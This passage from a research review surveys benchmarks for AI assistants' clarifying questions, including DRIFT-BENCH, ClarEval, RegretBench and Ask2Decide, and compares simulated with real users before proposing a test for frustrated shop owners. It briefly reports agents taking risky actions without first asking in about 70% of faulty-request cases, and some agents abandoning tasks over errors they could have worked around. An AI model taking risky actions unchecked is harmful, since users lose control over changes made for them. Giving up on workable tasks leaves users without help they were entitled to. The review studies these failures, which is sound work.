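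Luo and colleagues also report that models do worse as a conversation goes on, but their figures may not show this. GPT-4.1's reported accuracy fell from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. For all ten models, though, the second-turn figure is within a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average in the table. The second-turn figure therefore seems to be the share of conversations in which both choices were correct, which would fall even if the model were just as good on the second turn.

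### Faulty requests and unexpected replies

An agent that uses tools can do damage before it asks anything. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) took tasks that at least two of three models could complete and introduced one of four faults: an altered goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong detail, or ambiguous wording. It tested GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 on the original tasks, the faulty tasks, and the faulty tasks with permission to ask questions.

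On operating-system and database tasks, the faults cut success by 41% to 50% on average. Letting agents ask questions raised success by about 20 percentage points when the fault was in a detail. But on tasks that used online services, asking made the results worse, by 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Some agents stopped following the format the service required, and others gave up over technical errors they might have worked around. A test should therefore give the assistant the same tools it will have in real use.

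Bao and colleagues also recorded whether agents asked before taking a risky action. When the request contained a false assumption or a faulty detail, agents acted without asking first in about 70% of cases.

The simulated users had five personalities. Agents succeeded about 57% of the time with users who avoided giving details and about 70% of the time with hurried, impulsive ones. A hurried user is therefore not necessarily hard to help, provided they answer the question.

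Tests for coding agents also measure how quickly an agent gets the missing facts. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, March 2026) made 750 programming problems vague by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a loose one. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered about 64% of the missing requirements, but Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40 turns on average and Qwen3-Coder took 1.65.

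The average number of turns can mislead too, because it leaves out requirements the agent never recovered. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, looks quick at 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6% of the requirements. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% in 1.49 turns, partly by asking several questions in one message. A frustrated user might answer only the easiest one, so a test should count each question separately.

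Users also give replies that the assistant didn't plan for. Suppose the assistant asks whether the button works in a private window, and the shop owner replies, "it wants a password now". *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, June 2026) tests such replies using 50 fault-finding flowcharts from a manufacturer. Its 1,676 conversations come in pairs that are identical except that one includes replies the flowchart doesn't cover.

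The ten models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Small 24B, Nemotron 3 Super, two Qwen3 models and three Llama models. All had the full flowchart and were told not to choose a step if none fitted. They rarely invented a step (2.2% to 8.6% of cases). Much more often, they chose a real step that the reply gave them no reason to choose, which the researchers call forced mapping. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 15.7% of cases and Qwen3 30B in 67.4%. An automatic check could easily miss this mistake because the step is in the manual.

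After a mistake of either kind, the models chose the correct next step only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% to 85.0% in ordinary conversations. The test may exaggerate this drop, because the simulated operator carried on as planned whatever the model said. A real operator might have objected, or tried the wrong step and reported the result.

### Scoring a series of decisions

RegretBench tries to combine success and effort in one score. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (July 2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, treat clarification as a series of decisions about whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. A model receives an ambiguous question and can ask the simulated user up to five questions before answering. The score for each conversation is:

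score = success − cost − penalties

The model gets 1 point if it settles on the meaning the user had in mind and 0 otherwise. It loses more points the more text it produces, and it also loses points for faults such as asking irrelevant questions or asking questions after the meaning is clear.

Regret is how far the model's score falls below that of a reference strategy, which is given the possible meanings and the details that distinguish them. The researchers divide this regret by the reference strategy's gain over answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the reference strategy, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

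| Model | Success | Average turns | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were about equally successful, but Scout took so many more turns that, by this measure, it did little better than answering immediately. Difficult users can also make conversations longer without much effect on the success rate. When the simulated user contradicted itself, Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a cooperative user, but its average number of turns rose from 1.63 to 2.47.

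The scores depend heavily on the penalty the researchers chose for length. K2Think V2 could gain at most 1 point for success but lost 4.58 for length. Length is also a poor measure of the user's effort, since "Which browser version do you have?" is a short question that could take the shop owner several minutes to answer. For a support assistant, it would make more sense to base the penalty on the user's time.

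*Ask2Decide* tests whether the questions were worth asking. Tang, Fan and colleagues wrote its 43 planning tasks (*From Questions to Decisions*, November 2026), in which the user knows facts that the records lack. A program calculates which of these facts would change the best plan. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1 changes the plan, but a similar limit on vehicle 2 does not.

Of the four models the researchers tested, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) found out 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't, so their questions only slightly favored the relevant facts. The four models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts.

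The three models that regularly asked questions differed much more on their first plans than on their final ones. On a scale from 0 (a perfect plan) to 1 (an unworkable one), their first plans averaged between 0.60 and 0.82. After up to two revisions, the averages were between 0.42 and 0.45, because even a model that asked poor questions can tell from a rejection that something is wrong. For the shop owner, every rejection is another failed fix, so a test should score the first attempt separately.

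### How simulated users differ from people

Most of these tests use simulated users. Usually, a developer gives a language model a goal, some facts and a personality, and tells it to reply as that user. ClarEval uses a fixed script instead, with a prepared answer for each detail an agent might ask about. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the scripted user can't lose patience. RegretBench's software identifies which detail a question is about and then produces a suitable reply, so an agent can lose marks if the software misclassifies a good question.

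What the simulated user knows also matters. DRIFT-BENCH gives the simulated user both the original request and the faulty one, so the user can guide the agent towards the true goal. The shop owner can't guide the agent to the cause of the fault in this way, so a realistic simulated owner would know what appeared on the screen and what they had tried, but not whether the cause was A, B or C.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones. Several have done so since. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Tang and colleagues collected 79 conversations from 19 people and compared them with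 an ordinary simulator running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact (Tang and colleagues) | 43% | 7% |

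Simulated users generally made the agent's work easier by giving more information, staying polite and complaining less. A real customer who sees a bad plan may say only that it's wrong, as the shop owner did.

A better model or prompt doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Among models outside the GPT family, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general ability and resemblance to human users. When they told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people in the study were also acting, so customers with real losses may differ even more from simulators.

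Automatic scoring can be unreliable. In one set of shop and airline tasks, the agent succeeded only if it left the company's records exactly as specified. Users considered 70.6% of the scored failures successful, and 33% of the scored successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users can also misjudge an outcome, so a test needs both the user's opinion and a check of the system's records.

Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They also tested the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the American participants, it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American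 Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of about 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. A developer who tests only with simulators could therefore miss that an assistant serves some customers worse.

Developers can make simulators more realistic by basing them on human conversations. In Tang and colleagues' improved simulator, a program first decides how the simulated user will react, based on how often people reacted in each way. A language model then selects the facts to reveal, and another step words the reply. This roughly halved the overall difference from human replies, and the simulator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the 43% measured in people. But the agent's final plans were about equally good whether it talked with people, the ordinary simulator or the improved one. More realistic replies may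 therefore matter more for studying how an agent asks questions than for predicting its final success.

### When people use a model that knows the answer

A medical trial shows that tests without real users can be badly misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they chose, such as a web search.

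When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who chose their own source. Since the models could usually solve the cases, most of the drop must have come from the conversation, whether from what people told the model, how it replied or how they interpreted the reply. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

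All three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap could be smaller today. The scenarios were also invented, so participants were not ill or frightened. Still, the trial is a strong reason not to assume that an assistant able to diagnose a neatly written checkout problem can also help the shop owner.

### A test for upset, unclear users

The design below is a synthesis of methods from these studies and earlier ones, none of which has tried the whole combination.

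**Tests should start with real messages whose causes are known.** A shop platform could collect support messages, with permission, and keep those where an engineer reproduced the fault and saw it disappear after a specific repair. It should include messages from people who stopped replying if the engineers could still find the cause from the system's records. The developers would then recreate each fault in a test shop that the assistant can inspect.

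**Write matched versions.** Each message needs a calm version and an angry one with the same facts. The shop owner's message in a calm version might be:

> Checkout still isn't working. I click the button and nothing happens. You said you had fixed this. Please fix it.

People should check that the facts match. The test also needs clear requests as controls, such as "Checkout works in a private window, so how do I clear the old copy from my normal one?" An assistant that asks for more details there is asking unnecessary questions. Some cases should have nothing wrong with the shop, as in FaulT-Bench, to catch assistants that invent a fault.

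**Simulated users should be able to answer only some questions.** For each case, the developers would list what the user already knows, what they could find out and what they can't answer. The simulated shop owner could open a private window but not read the browser's error log. If the assistant asked about the log, they might say "no idea", guess or ignore the question. As with simulated users for training, the chance that the user leaves should depend on how the conversation is going. Some facts should emerge only once work has started, as in *HiL Bench*, so that the assistant can't ask everything at the beginning.

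One run per case is not enough, because *CAR-bench* (July 2026) found large gaps between what agents could do occasionally and what they could do consistently. Testers can also compare the calm and angry versions of each case directly. Suppose an assistant solves 150 of 200 problems when the user is calm and 140 when the user is angry, with 20 solved only in the calm version and 10 only in the angry one. If anger had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so this would be weak evidence that anger made the assistant worse.

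**Keep the scores separate.**

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Problem solved | A test order goes through, and the user agrees that the problem is gone |
| Correct cause | The assistant's diagnosis matches the confirmed cause |
| Asking at the right time | How often it gets a necessary fact before acting, and how often it questions a clear request |
| Burden on the user | Number of questions, wrong attempts and minutes, including a separate score for the first attempt |
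| User's feelings | Ratings from real users, and how many leave early |

An assistant that finds a fact in the shop's records should get the same credit as one that asks the user for it. A checklist like the one Zhao and colleagues used in AskBench would show which facts the assistant still lacked when it acted.

**Testing should move from simulated users to real ones.** Simulators make it practical to compare many versions of an assistant and find obvious faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people then complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the assistants rank in the same order as they did with simulated users. Testers could then randomly assign real customers to one of the best two assistants and give them a quick way to reach a person. About 300 conversations with each assistant would give a good chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% success.

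A week later, the developers would check whether orders are still going through and whether the owner has reported the same problem again. Reloading the page might fix the checkout at first, but if the site still makes browsers store old pages, the problem could return after the next update. If the owner doesn't answer the follow-up message and the shop's records don't show whether the fix lasted, the developers should count the result as unknown, not as a success.
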